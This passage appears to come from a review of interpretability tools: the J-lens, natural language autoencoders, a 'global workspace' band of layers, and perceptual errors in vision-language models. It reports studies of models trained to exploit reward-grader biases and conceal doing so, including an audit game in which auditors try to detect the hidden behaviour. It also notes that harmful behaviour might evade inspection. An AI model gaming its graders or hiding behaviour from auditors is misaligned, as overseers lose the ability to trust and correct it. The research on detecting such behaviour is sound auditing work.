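Even so, Nanda accepts its central claims, partly because he and two junior researchers reproduced some of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. Swaps had a "weak but positive" effect on the model's reports. Tests on multilingual text and typos worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. A post titled *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports failure on a small model from 2019. The lens is at least easy to check. Nanda says that ten short prompts work almost as well as 1,000, and that his team fitted a lens to a model with 397 billion weights in about an hour.

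The J-lens detected more than the logit lens in two studies, but the difference was large in only one. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit flaws in its own grading system and hide that it did so. Even on unrelated questions, "reward" and "bias" were among the J-lens's top tokens, while the logit lens showed neither. The difference was much smaller in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), which counted the prompts where each lens detected a token that the model Minerva-7B had suppressed. In each of four depth ranges, the J-lens detected the token in two to four more prompts than the logit lens did, for example 23 against 20.

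Anyone who uses the lens as a detector also has to decide which words to count. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared lists of test-related words on a model built to show unspoken awareness of tests. It used the list from Gurnee and colleagues and several others, from minimal to extended. For each list, it added up the probabilities the lens gave to the words and measured how well the total separated cases with the behaviour from cases without it. An auditor who does not know in advance which words matter has no such labelled cases to compare lists with.

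Several groups are modifying the lens. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a network. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports a variant whose readings there are more coherent and whose directions have stronger causal effects. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens keeps one matrix per layer but changes how researchers estimate it. These results are early and come mostly from the people who built the variants.

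### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, gets only the description and has to produce the original activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

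- average of ‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

The reconstruction score is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 if it produces a perfect copy. The reported scores for trained NLAs were 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require a description to be true or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became gibberish while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" about at a given point in a text. The descriptions are easy to read partly because the training starts with imitating these plausible guesses.

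Editing a description can test whether what it describes affects the model's output. After Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit", which the model went on to use as its rhyme. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had therefore captured something that influences the rhyme, but the test does not show that every sentence in it is accurate.

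Many of the sentences are false. One description of the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens are more often true. These patterns come from claims about the input text, and a reader can't check claims about the model's internal reasoning in the same way.

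Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the objective itself, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. If the verbaliser wrote "wet cardboard" for every crushed box, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild the crushed-box activation from those words, and the score would be high. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result from Chalnev that fits this argument. Descriptions from a closely related tool identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

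More training doesn't reliably fix this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs reveal things the model didn't mention, such as a fabrication. Every score improved early in training, but some fell as training continued. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, whereas Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report that it rises. The two groups worked with different models, which may explain the discrepancy. Both of the newer papers propose modified NLAs that make fewer false claims.

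The most demanding test so far is an audit game described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that grade AI models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal it. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. With natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and no access to the training data, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time. Without NLAs, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

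NLAs made the auditor at least four times as likely to succeed, but it still failed in about six audits out of seven. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers applied the NLAs at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. NLAs at a later layer identified individual biases but never the grading systems behind them, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. When the auditor could search the pretraining documents, it often found the fictitious study almost immediately, and NLAs gave no further benefit.

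NLAs also take a lot of compute. They write about 500 tokens for each activation, so running them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Auditors instead use them on selected passages and check the results by other means. This worked well when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They searched the data and found prompts that had been translated into English while the answers were left in the original language.

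## Whether trained networks have separate stages

Probes, patches and the J-lens all read or change individual activations. Inspecting a stage also requires the model to have stages, and apart from stacking the layers, no engineer put any there. The case for inspecting a trained network stage by stage is a short argument:

1. An observer can inspect a system stage by stage only if its functions are separable inside it.
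2. Training separates some functions from others.
3. Therefore stage-by-stage inspection can work for part of what the system does.

The first premise requires that an observer be able to change the content of one function while the others keep working. The functions don't need separate locations. Soar has no module for reasoning, yet an observer can follow every inference in its record of rule firings. But if replacing "thin padding" with "a fall" also scrambled the insurance assistant's reading of the policy, an observer couldn't tell from a changed decision whether the padding had mattered. Psychologists look for this kind of separation in patients with brain injuries and call it a dissociation. A patient who can't form new memories but speaks normally is evidence that memory and speech depend on partly different machinery.

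The second premise is an empirical claim, and there is good reason to doubt it. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, however it does so, and the model could therefore mix the functions together in every layer. Nanda, in the reviews by Dehaene and colleagues, explains why he expected some order anyway. A hard prediction takes several steps, and the model has to keep the intermediate results somewhere. If many circuits (groups of components that carry out one computation) produce or use the same result, it is efficient for them to represent it in the same way. The insurance assistant, for example, might need "transit damage" to apply the policy, estimate the payment and write the letter. A result that one circuit produces for just one other circuit needs no common format. If Nanda is right, training should separate widely shared results from those that pass between only two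 circuits, which is a different division from the one between perception, memory, reasoning and decision-making.

### Three bands of layers

The best evidence of separation comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how similar the J-lens vectors of different tokens are at each layer, and compared these patterns between layers. They found three blocks of layers, which they call "sensory" (roughly the first third of the network), "workspace" (from about 38% to 92% of its depth) and "motor" (the short remainder).

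One of their examples shows the difference between the middle and late bands. They told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first in a range of middle layers. In the last few layers, it instead showed "edly", the text the model was about to write.

Four further measurements change at or near the borders:

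| Measurement | Early band | Middle band | Late band |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top words include the model's actual next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Jumps |
| How sharply the readout peaks on a few words | Hardly at all | Sharply | Less sharply |
| How long a word stays on top across neighbouring tokens | No longer than chance | Longest | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the available dimensions that the lens vectors spread over | Small | Large | Larger still |

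The third measurement is the most informative for an observer, because a word that stays top-ranked as the text continues can't merely be a repeat of the current token or a prediction of the next one.

The borders between the three stages are less sharp than their names suggest. In some models the transition is gradual or the blocks contain smaller blocks, and sampling only 25 layers made the borders look sharper than they are. Gurnee and colleagues also chose the late border after looking at the data. They have no principled definition that separates a workspace representation from a motor one, and the model's next token sometimes appears in the middle band too.

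The early border has a more serious problem, because all these measurements depend on the J-lens. The lens estimates an activation's effect on the final layer, and the early layers are furthest from it. If the lens fails at that distance, the early band would look empty whatever it contained. Gurnee and colleagues leave this possibility open. However, when they gave the model ambiguous inputs, a measurement that doesn't use the lens showed the model beginning to settle on one interpretation at about the same depth, 38%. This suggests that something changes there, but it doesn't show that the early layers contain nothing the model could report. The name "sensory" also goes beyond the evidence, because a layer the lens can't read isn't necessarily one that carries out perception.

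### The same information in different tasks

The bands show where readable content appears, but not which functions depend on it. To test that, Gurnee and colleagues kept the information constant and varied the task. The test used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, and it included the Spanish-to-French swap. After the swap, the model called the Spanish passage French, gave the French word for "hello", named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. These answers followed the swap on almost every trial.

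The swap barely affected two other tasks. The model still continued the passage in Spanish, and it still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence, although the swap should have made the surrounding text look French too. The lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often in all the tasks, so an observer who read only the lens could not have known that the model didn't use this content in two of them.

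However, the swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the model might have continued in Spanish because it could still draw on the passage. A second experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every token. It used eleven passages with lines of roughly equal length. A language model continuing such a text has to keep track of how many characters are in a line to break the next one at the right place. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue the text, to state the length of a line, or to give the first letter of that number. Their swap replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties.

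For one passage, the results were:

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | Same line break |
| State the length | At 20 tokens | 46 | 65 |
| Give its first letter | At more than 20 tokens | F | S |

The model needs the length in all three cases, but the length entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or do something unusual with it. The unchanged line break is weak evidence, since the lens found no number there to swap. Still, the model must have represented the length in some other form, because it broke the line correctly. The language experiment and this one show different ways a reading can mislead, since the J-space may contain information the task doesn't use or lack information it does use.

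Layers within the middle band also seem to differ in function, with the earlier ones mattering much less for giving an answer than for suppressing it. In an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe in their commentary, the model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for the implied concept from the early part of the workspace barely affected the model's ability to name it, but made the model fail to avoid it about five times as often. Removing the vector from the late part made the model less likely to produce the concept under both instructions.

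### Removing most of the J-space

Swapping single words doesn't show how much the model depends on the J-space in general, so Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token. They varied how many layers they did this in and tested the model on fourteen tasks. They left in the directions for the ten words the model was most likely to write next, so that the ablation wouldn't simply delete the answer.

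Even the heaviest ablation had almost no effect on five tasks: answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, picking the odd one out, extracting an answer from a text, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On seven others, the model fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These were decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, translating, writing sonnets and multi-hop reasoning, where the answer depends on an unstated intermediate fact. Accuracy on multi-hop questions fell almost to zero.

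The ablated model still wrote fluently, and its predictions at most points in ordinary text changed much less than on the multi-hop questions. The predictions that did change usually depended on working out something about the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the J-space, the model gave a plausible but generic continuation.

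Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning and that routine processing can do without it, but another explanation also fits much of the pattern. In all five spared tasks, the model chooses from a few options or copies words from the text, while in the seven damaged tasks it has to come up with the words itself. J-lens vectors are directions that promote words, so removing them might impair word-finding more than reasoning. Keeping the vectors for the ten most likely next words only partly guards against this, because the model may already be preparing words it will write later.

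The remaining two tasks are evidence against the word-finding explanation. Both use the same school mathematics problems, but the model writes out its working in one and gives only the answer in the other. Ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its working, although it then had to find far more words. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to carry in the J-space. On balance, the ablation shows a dissociation, but probably not one exactly between reasoning and everything else.

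### The comparison with the brain

The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. The theory describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation. One processor's results become available to the others only if they enter a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts them to all the processors. Dehaene and Naccache, together with Jean-Pierre Changeux, proposed that neurons with long-range connections might do this by amplifying one representation, sustaining it and sharing it across the cortex. They regard this as an account of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and only the organisation of information matters for inspection.

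Dehaene and Naccache find the resemblance to the J-space close, partly because of the evidence for broadcasting. In the middle band, the MLP layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Gurnee and colleagues also identified the 1% of attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer) that were best at carrying J-lens directions from one token to another. When the researchers implanted a concept in the model's activations, the model normally named it in 54% of trials, but with these heads switched off it did so in 9%. Switching them off changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for random heads. The researchers produced this further dissociation by disabling parts of the network, without deleting any words.

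The theory predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the J-space has no units of its own, because its directions use the same units as everything else in the network. An auditor therefore can't monitor the workspace by recording a particular group of units, and switching off a unit is likely to disturb several functions.

The brain's workspace also relies on loops that keep a representation active, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Successive layers, and the text that the model writes and then reads back, may partly take the place of those loops. Dehaene and Naccache also initially questioned whether content enters the J-space in an all-or-nothing way and whether the J-space holds too much. Later experiments partly answered both questions.

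A third difference is that trained networks may have no specialised processors. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown any encapsulated modules outside the J-space. In another of the commentaries, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possible moral status of AI systems, suggest that there may be only many circuits of varying sophistication. If so, a researcher who looks for perception and memory modules that feed the workspace may be looking for parts that don't exist.

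They also question how unified the J-space is. They accept that it is a privileged set of representations, which the model can report and reason with. They consider the evidence inconclusive that it is a privileged stream, whose members influence one another and share the mechanisms by which they enter and take effect. The J-lens selects directions with large effects on the output, so their influence is unsurprising. The attention heads might also carry only fragments of the J-space, since the reported scores are averages. If the representations form a stream, an auditor might find and monitor a single mechanism that all of them pass through, but if they are only a set, each may enter through its own mechanism.

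Most of the variance in the activations lies outside the J-space. This part had little influence when the model had to name a concept, but it contains most of the features that sparse autoencoders find, many of which track syntax and other low-level details. The information the model uses to place line breaks must be there as well.

### Replications in other models

Nanda's team also looked for the bands in Qwen 3.6 27B. They found blocks of similar layers, but Nanda describes them as "notably less clean". The middle band looked like two or three overlapping bands, which would make four or five in the whole network. So three bands may be a reasonable summary of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not of transformers in general.

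Nanda's team also got weaker results on multi-hop questions. In Claude, swapping an intermediate fact works at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests the model works out the fact first and then uses it. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. The model may get from France to Paris, for example, by adding a general "capital city" direction, and so hardly need a separate step. He still believes models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but he is less sure of its finer properties, and thinks some of the evidence has other explanations or won't hold for other models.

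A second group, Wang and Reid (2026), found better support for the early border in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. They fitted their own lenses to the same 64-layer Qwen model, asked it what the largest land animal eats, and counted the related concepts that it represented but never wrote. These concepts were missing below layer 20 and appeared throughout layers 24 to 48. Layer 24 is 37.5% of the way through the network, almost exactly where the middle band begins in Claude. The late border was less consistent. In a prompt about sport, the unwritten concepts disappeared from the last eight layers while the words the model wrote remained, but in the animal prompt some unwritten concepts persisted almost to the end.

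Wang and Reid mainly wanted to test whether a workspace still forms when a model uses the same layers repeatedly. Ouro-2.6B sends its activations through a stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 has two layers at each end and a four-layer core between them, which Wang and Reid ran sixteen times. They treated each use of a layer as a separate layer, so they could apply the J-lens as if the network were very deep.

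Ouro rebuilds its workspace in every loop. Given a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens showed only words like "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" from the second loop onward. Ouro's developers had trained it to produce a readable prediction at the end of every loop, so each loop converts its conclusions, such as "Italy", into that format and the next loop converts them back. An edit to the workspace lasts only if the researcher repeats it in all the remaining loops. The stage exists, but it recurs in every loop, so a researcher who looked for it at one fixed depth would miss three of its four occurrences.

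Huginn has no fixed band. Wang and Reid found readable content wherever they aimed a lens, but each lens could read only the one or two repetitions before its target. The answer to an easy question appeared by the second or third repetition and remained readable through all sixteen. The model was recomputing this answer from the input, which it receives again at every repetition, rather than storing it. When Wang and Reid replaced the input partway through with a different question, the model switched to the new question's answer in all 30 tests, and the old answer faded within about two repetitions.

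In these models, too, the ability to report a concept was separate from the ability to use it in other ways. Huginn could put concepts it had computed itself into words 98% of the time, but in 97 attempts it never named a concept that the researchers had injected. Ouro could name injected concepts. In Claude, the same J-lens directions serve both purposes, so a researcher might easily have mistaken the two abilities for one.

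Wang and Reid also caught an error that is relevant to the earlier work. When they first read Huginn with lenses aimed at only four points, content seemed to build up over the repetitions. When they placed a lens close to every repetition, the increase disappeared, and the amount of content stayed roughly level until the final layers. Differences in the distance between the layer and the lens's target had produced the trend. All the lenses for Claude aim at the final layer, so this distance is greatest in the early band, which looks empty. Lenses aimed at a nearer layer would be a good test of whether that band really has no readable content.

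### How far partial separation helps an observer

The second premise therefore holds in a limited form. Training can separate information that a model can report and use flexibly from information that drives routine processing. This doesn't imply separate stages for perceiving, remembering, reasoning and deciding, because the workspace carries information for several of these functions at once.

Even if a network has separate stages, an observer still needs to know which part of its work she can inspect. Gurnee and colleagues say that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space, and that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space. Suppose the insurance assistant had learned from thousands of examples to refuse claims from one depot. The depot might affect its decisions without appearing in the lens, much as line length affects line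 breaks. If an auditor asked the assistant about the depot, the information might then enter the J-space, as the line length did when someone asked for it. But she would be inspecting how the assistant answers her question, rather than how it refused the earlier claims, when nobody had asked about the depot.

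## Perception

Perception turns raw input into a representation that the rest of a system can use. When the customer photographs her parcel, the camera records how much red, green and blue light reached each point of its sensor. This is only sensing, because nothing in the resulting file of millions of numbers represents a box. The insurance assistant has perceived the damage once it has an internal state that represents a crushed corner and that later processing can compare with the policy. Its conclusion that the box fell is an inference, since the photo would look the same if somebody had kicked the box.

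Perception is sometimes hard to separate from inference. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes J-lens readings in which a model recognises a face in an image and identifies the biological function of a protein from its raw sequence. Both may involve the same kind of computation. One workable rule is to call content perceived if an observer can check it just by looking at the input, and inferred otherwise. By this rule, the model perceives the face, which anyone can see in the image, and infers the protein's function, which takes laboratory work to check.

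### From pixels to the language model

Open vision-language models usually have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025, *Hidden in plain sight*). A typical encoder shrinks a photo to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch consists of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. A learned matrix turns these values into a vector, the encoder adds information about the patch's position, and a stack of transformer layers updates each patch's vector using information from the others. The projector, often a network of just one or two layers, then converts each of the 576 vectors to the length the language model uses.

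Shrinking an image before it reaches the encoder can remove details. If a phone photo is 4,000 pixels wide and a tear in the cardboard spans 100 of them, the tear is about eight pixels wide after shrinking, which is less than one patch. Newer models accept larger images, but they also have a size limit.

The details an encoder keeps depend on its training. OpenAI trained CLIP, a widely used encoder, to match pictures with their captions, so its training did little to make it keep details that rarely appear in captions. Meta trained DINOv2 on images without text. Fu and colleagues found that DINOv2 did better than CLIP on tasks that depend on spatial detail, such as matching points between two pictures.

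Visual information also spreads once it reaches the language model. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) found that vision-language models store global information about an image in the representations of the user's question, such as the words "describe the image". An observer who examined only the 576 image positions would miss the information stored there.

### Perception in a text-only model

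A text-only model takes in text through a tokenizer, which splits many words into fragments that the model then has to put back together. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found in *From Tokens to Words* that language models combine a word's fragments into a representation of the whole word at its last fragment, mostly in the early and middle layers.

A model also has to keep track of where it is in a text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced one such ability in Claude 3.5 Haiku almost from start to finish. They gave the model text with line breaks at a fixed width. Nothing in the input states how long a token or a line is, so the model works out where to break the line in four steps:

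1. Attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The activations for successive counts lie along a curve that takes up only about six dimensions of the residual stream.
2. The model represents the width of the earlier lines along a similar curve.
3. Other attention heads rotate one curve against the other, so that the match between them is strongest when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they indicate how many characters remain.
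4. The model combines this number with the length of the likely next word. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a simple flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

If the lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has 43, seven remain. "Lamp" fits after a space, while "cardboard" needs a new line.

The researchers confirmed the account by replacing the count in the activations with a different one, which changed the model's prediction of a line break accordingly. They could also produce something like an optical illusion with the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that compare two versions of a program. These characters drew the counting heads' attention away from the last line break, and the model misjudged the length of the line. The researchers could see the count itself go wrong, so the error was clearly one of perception.

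Few other perceptual abilities would be this easy to trace, because the correct count is known at every token and the researchers could always check their readings against it. There is no comparable scale for damage to a box. The choice of tool also mattered. The line-length swap showed that the count stays out of the J-space during ordinary writing, so the J-lens alone would not have found it.

### Reading what a vision model registers

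For years the standard way to inspect an image classifier was a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that matter most to the output. The simplest version computes how much the score for a label such as "damaged" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Many refinements produced cleaner pictures. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested these methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that reflects what the network learned should change substantially under this test. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed. The latter two methods behaved much like edge detectors, and people had found their maps convincing because an object's edges seem like a sensible thing for a classifier to attend to.

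Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image the network's output is sensitive to. If the image shows a parcel, a bright patch over one corner could mean that the network detected either a dent or the courier's logo there.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) reports single units in CLIP that respond to one concept in several forms. One responds to photos of spiders, images of the word "spider", and drawings of Spider-Man. Such units also explain why CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Most units, however, respond to several unrelated things, so researchers moved from studying units to studying features.

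In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP. By changing the strength of a feature in the encoder, they could steer what LLaVA, a vision-language model, wrote about an image, without altering its language model. The features therefore affected the model's output, which a saliency map can't establish. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found that as the vectors for image patches passed through LLaVA's language model, they came to resemble the vectors for words describing what the patches showed. Removing the patches that showed an object reduced the model's accuracy at identifying it by more than 70%, so information about the object was still mostly in those patches.

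A model's description of a picture is poor evidence of what it perceived. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites studies in which vision-language models described images that nobody had supplied, or claimed to have looked at an image again when they hadn't. It also cites a finding that models mention the influence of visual cues even less often than the influence of text cues.

### When a model settles on one reading

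Some input is ambiguous, and an observer may want to know whether the model registered the ambiguity or dropped it straight away. Gurnee and colleagues created ambiguous input by mixing words. In a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of the embeddings of two countries, A and B:

- e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised α from 0 to 1 each time. At every layer they then measured how far the activation had moved from pure B towards pure A. In symbols, this share is:

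- s = (h_α − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The value s is defined as 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers it followed the mixture smoothly, so a blend with 40% of A gave an s of roughly 0.4. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the middle band begins, s stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at some threshold value of α. Even for the most ambiguous blends, s was near 1 in some sentences and near 0 in others, with few values in between. The J-lens began to show the country a few layers into the network for clear inputs, but only from about the 38% mark for the most ambiguous ones.

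If photos behave in the same way, an auditor who wants to know whether the assistant registered a doubtful corner as doubtful has to look in the early layers, where the J-lens works worst. It is far from certain that they do. The later layers learned only from pure tokens, since no real text contains a token that is 40% France and 60% Spain. Their tendency to treat a mixed token as one country or the other may be weak evidence of how they treat a blurred photograph.

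Dehaene and Naccache propose a test that would come closer. They would show a multimodal model an image at gradually increasing contrast and check whether its content enters the J-space suddenly, at a threshold, while activity in the earlier layers rises steadily. They would also show images exactly at the threshold and see whether the responses split into two groups. The experiment on countries answers part of their question, but it tests which of two things the model registers. The contrast test would examine whether the model registers a thing at all, which is the usual question about a faint crack in a lamp. People respond differently to the same faint image from one trial to the next, but a network computes essentially the same activations every time, so the experimenters would have to vary the surrounding text or add noise to the image.

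### Telling a perceptual error from a later one

Suppose the assistant writes that a box with a crushed corner looks intact. The encoder may have failed to register the damage. The encoder may have registered it, but the language model may not have used that information. Or the language model may have used it but given more weight to something else, such as the fact that most boxes arrive undamaged. The customer sees the same sentence in all three cases, but the engineer has to fix a different part of the system in each.

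Fu and colleagues looked for the loss by testing encoders with and without the language model. In one task, a picture has a dot on it, a second picture of the same scene has four lettered dots, and the right answer is the letter at the matching point. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its vectors for the five points and picked the most similar. They then put the same question to a vision-language model built on that encoder, and finally repeated it with a blank image. For DINOv2, two of the six tasks came out as follows:

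| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a point between two pictures | 82% | 17% | 25% |
| Judging which of two objects is closer | 89% | 65% | 60% |

The full model did worse than guessing on the matching task, even though the researchers could still extract the relevant information after the projector and in most layers of the language model. They then trained each of the three parts separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Training the language model helped most.

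The comparison is somewhat unfair to the full model. A researcher who compares five vectors already knows where the five dots are, while the model has to find the dots, read the letters and connect the two. After training, the language model attended more to the labelled points, which suggests that finding them was part of the difficulty. The main experiments also used small open models with a 2023 design, but Fu and colleagues saw the same drop in three more widely used open models whose developers had trained the encoder and language model together.

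Whether to call this a perceptual error depends on where perception ends. If it ends at the encoder, DINOv2 perceived the matching points and the language model failed to use them. If perception means producing something the rest of the system can use, the system never perceived them. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues' explanation favours the second description. They argue that training mostly teaches these models to move visual information into the space of text, so a model can reason only about things that correspond to a concept it has words for. The language model should therefore be more likely to be able to use information about a crushed corner than about the position of a dot on a wall, which has no name.

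A strong language model may also make up for visual features that lack context. Takishita, Gala and colleagues found evidence of this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* by disabling parts of the attention computation in three models built on CLIP.

### When remembered facts override the image

The third kind of error occurs when a model knows how something normally looks. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a bird, and asked five leading models of the time to count. Every model got every question right on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, average accuracy was 17% (2% for animal legs), and 76% of all answers would have been right for the normal version.

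A linear probe on vision encoders, by contrast, identified the number of legs correctly 95% of the time. Vo and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoders represent the extra leg and that the language model's bias causes the wrong answers. The probe is weaker evidence than it appears, because the five models were closed, so the encoders it tested must have come from other models. An image generator had also added the extra legs, and the probe might have learned to detect traces of the editing. Removing the background provides more convincing evidence because it changed the input to the same five models. Their accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, although the change added no information about the count.

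In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) designed controls to separate the two kinds of error. They took 27 classic optical illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal because of the circles around them, and changed the pictures so that the right answer was reversed. Each picture had a control version without the elements that cause the illusion. A model scored only if it correctly answered both a question and its opposite, such as "same?" and "different?".

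GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the reversed ones. A model that guessed but kept its two answers consistent would have scored about 50%, so GPT-5 must have kept giving the textbook answer. On the controls, where there was no famous illusion to remember, its score fell from 96.6% to 52.2%. The drop for illusions was 1.97 times the drop for controls. Sun and colleagues read a ratio well above 1 as memory overriding the image, and a ratio below 1, which they found for the Qwen models, as a limit in visual processing. They conclude that perception and memory compete in Claude Opus 4.1.

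The drop on the controls gets too little attention. GPT-5 lost 44 points on these pictures, which contain nothing to remember, and this looks like an ordinary failure to notice a difference in size. The ratio is therefore a rough guide to whether memory or failure to see the difference is the larger problem in a given model, but it can mislead for weak models. For example, the smallest Qwen model had a ratio of 0.13, but it gave the same answer to opposite questions almost half the time, so its scores are poor evidence about its vision.

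### Models from 2026

Newer models still make these mistakes, though somewhat less often. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some body part or component. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. In 77% of the errors, the model gave the normal count. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones, so a test using only normal pictures would have suggested that it counts well.

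People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, but that figure is based on a majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. In Vo and colleagues' test, people under time pressure scored between about 45% and 96%, depending on the task. The gap between people and AI models is real, but its size depends on which human scores are used for comparison.

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to find the source of the error. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were getting the normal count from recognising the parrot in the picture. Four other changes helped a little:

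| Change | Models tested | Gain on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warn that the picture may be altered | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Strengthen attention to the parts to count | 14 | 3.3 points |

The last row is the most direct evidence that the models have visual information they don't use, because strengthening attention adds no information to the image. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) reports consistent improvements in several model families from a related method, which masks the image according to where the deeper layers attend.

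The intervention recovered only 3.3 points of the 42-point gap, even though Alzahrani and colleagues chose the best of twelve settings for each model. Underused evidence may explain only a minority of the errors, and the rest may come from encoders that blur the detail or from a format the language model can't read. Or a better intervention might recover much more. The test doesn't show how well the strongest models do when they reason at length, because reasoning was off by default and the four models tested with it on were all open models.

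The models had more trouble with missing parts than with extra ones. When the researchers removed something, such as one of four legs, the models still gave the normal count 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when the researchers added something. A missing leg has no patches of its own for the model to attend to. The errors on missing parts are more worrying for the insurer, because damage often consists of missing parts.

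### What full inspection would require

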